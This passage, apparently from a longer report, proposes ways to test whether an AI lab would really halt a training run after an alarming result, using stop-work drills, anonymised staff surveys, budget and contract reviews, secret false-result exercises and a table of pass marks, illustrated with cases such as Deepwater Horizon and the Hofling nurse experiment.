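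Giving people the authority to stop work doesn't ensure that they will use it. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that authority under company policy on 20 April 2010. That evening, during a test of whether the well was sealed, pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero. After some discussion, the crew and BP's representatives decided the reading had a harmless explanation and carried on. The well blew out a few hours later, killing eleven people.

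About five weeks earlier, outside reviewers had surveyed the crew. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, the reviewers thought the rig was relatively strong in many areas of safety management, but 46 percent of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The favourable overall judgement was misleading, and the answer about reprisals was a real warning even if fear didn't cause the crew to misread the pressure test. A lab should likewise examine its worst answers closely, even when the average is good.

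Toyota's factories make raising an alarm less daunting. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, which calls a team leader to help. The assembly line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. A lab could adopt a similar rule. The reviewer who sees a serious alert would freeze the job at once, and the teams on call would then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they couldn't, the job would stay frozen. In September, such a rule would have stopped the run at about 10:05.

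The lab should count how often staff use their stop-work authority and how often they turn out to be wrong. A year without a stop may mean nothing went wrong, but it may also mean people are afraid to use it. A few false alarms are a better sign than none, provided nobody suffers for them. However, a reviewer can't sensibly order an eight-week halt alone. Stop-work authority protects the lab during the first hours, and executives still have to decide what happens after that.

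### Other work, budgets and contracts

A lab that is willing and able to stop can still find the halt unbearable after two weeks. It should therefore check in advance whether it could sustain the full eight weeks. Each affected team should list the work it would do instead, and someone outside the team should check that this work wouldn't advance the halted model.

The finance department should estimate the cost of the delay. If the lab expects the new model to bring in an extra $500 million a month, an eight-week delay would cost roughly $900 million in postponed or lost revenue, plus the cost of any idle chips. Executives have a strong reason to doubt a bad result if their budget works only when the model arrives on time.

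Lawyers should look for contracts that promise a particular model by a particular date. The lab could instead promise customers its best released model, or add a clause that allows delays for safety. It should also check for bonuses that depend on the release date, especially for anyone who helps decide whether a trigger is met. Budgets and contracts are less easily distorted than survey answers by a desire to look good, so they are probably the most reliable evidence available without a drill.

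### Can a lab pass without being ready?

The survey's obvious weakness is that respondents don't have to do what they say they would do. In a 1966 experiment by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger claiming to be a doctor phoned 22 hospital nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one were about to do so when the researchers stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

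Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. So people don't always behave worse than they predict, and staff may find it easier to resist a bad order if they understand the danger and can consult someone. In both experiments, though, the researchers had to test the nurses to find out what they would do.

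Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in 2006 and also found that interventions which changed people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by only 0.36. People may predict more accurately when asked about their colleagues. In a study by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, 83 percent of students predicted that they would buy a flower for charity, but they expected only 56 percent of other students to do so, and 43 percent actually did. This is one reason to ask employees what "we" would do, although they may be too optimistic about their company as well as themselves.

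Leaders could also coach staff to give the right answers. An outside organisation should therefore run the survey and withhold from managers the answers of any group smaller than ten. Coaching doesn't undermine the two factual questions, because an employee who has learned who can stop the run is better prepared.

For the most sensitive question, the surveyor can use a technique that hides individual answers. Each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads tick "yes", and those who get tails say truthfully whether they doubt that the lab would complete the stop. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin or from real doubt, but the surveyor can still estimate how many staff have doubts. If 70 percent of respondents tick "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and the other 20 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40 percent of the staff have doubts.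 With 150 respondents, the margin of error on that estimate is about 15 percentage points either way. The method protects staff who are afraid to be honest, but it can't help if coaching has changed their minds.

Drills lack real stakes, which can change how people behave. Volunteers in aircraft evacuation trials usually leave in an orderly way, but when Helen Muir and colleagues at Cranfield offered a bonus to those who got out first, people jammed together in narrow gaps. A lab's drill will probably also go more smoothly than a real halt.

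A lab can make a drill more realistic by keeping its date secret. Physicists at LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves, agreed that a small team could secretly add a false signal to their data. The team did so in September 2010. The other scientists analysed the signal for months and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was false.

A lab could let an outside evaluator insert a false result with the consent of a board committee. Staff would know that this might happen, but not when, and would have to treat every result as real until the committee said otherwise. The committee would have to reveal the truth before the lab told customers or investors anything, so the exercise would test the decision and the first day or so of the halt, but not whether the executives' resolve would last eight weeks. Staff might also dismiss a real warning as a test, so the lab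 shouldn't do this often.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has checked a readiness score against what a lab later did. There are too few labs and too few halts to do this soon. Even with ten cases, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the correlation in the Swedish labour wards was about 0.48. Labs could make an eventual comparison possible by giving their scores to an outside evaluator before any bad result arrives.

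Until then, nobody should read a good score as a probability that the lab will keep its promise. But a failed drill doesn't need the same kind of validation, because if staff can't stop a run during a rehearsal, when conditions are easier, there is little reason to expect them to do so under pressure.

### Which results count as failure

The lab should set the pass marks before it starts, and failing any one of them should count as failing the whole test, because an excellent survey result doesn't help a lab that can't stop its largest run. The table lists suggested pass marks.

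| Part of the test | What counts as failure | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | More than one in ten of the people on call can't say who may stop the run | Name one person for every shift |
| Timed halt | No order within 30 minutes of the alert, or the run continues for more than a minute after the order | Give the reviewer the duty to stop, or repair the switch |
| Tabletop exercise | Executives miss the deadline, or would halt a rival's model but not their own | Give the decision to someone who didn't choose the project |
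| Documents | A team has no other work, or a contract or bonus penalises the delay | Write the missing plan and change the terms |
| Survey | Any group averages below 3 on commitment or leaders' support, or two groups differ by more than one point | Interview the most doubtful group |

Low agreement within a group isn't on the list, because it can have several causes. It is a reason to check each team separately against the same pass marks.

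A lab that fails several parts should first make sure that someone can stop a run immediately. Setting this up takes days and helps with almost any emergency. The lab should deal with contracts and bonuses next, since they take months to change and give people a reason to resist. It should try to persuade reluctant staff only after that. Speeches and posters might raise the survey scores without changing what anyone would do, and they would make the next survey harder to interpret.

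The lab in the worked example fails because its safety staff average 2.5 and its executives are two points more confident. Its leaders should have an outsider ask the safety staff which past decisions made them doubtful. If the staff cite warnings that executives overruled, the lab should change who decides before it spends anything on training. If the staff are unaware of the executives' plans, the lab should show them the plans and let them watch a drill. If they still doubt the promise, the executives should tell the board that the lab may be unable to keep it.
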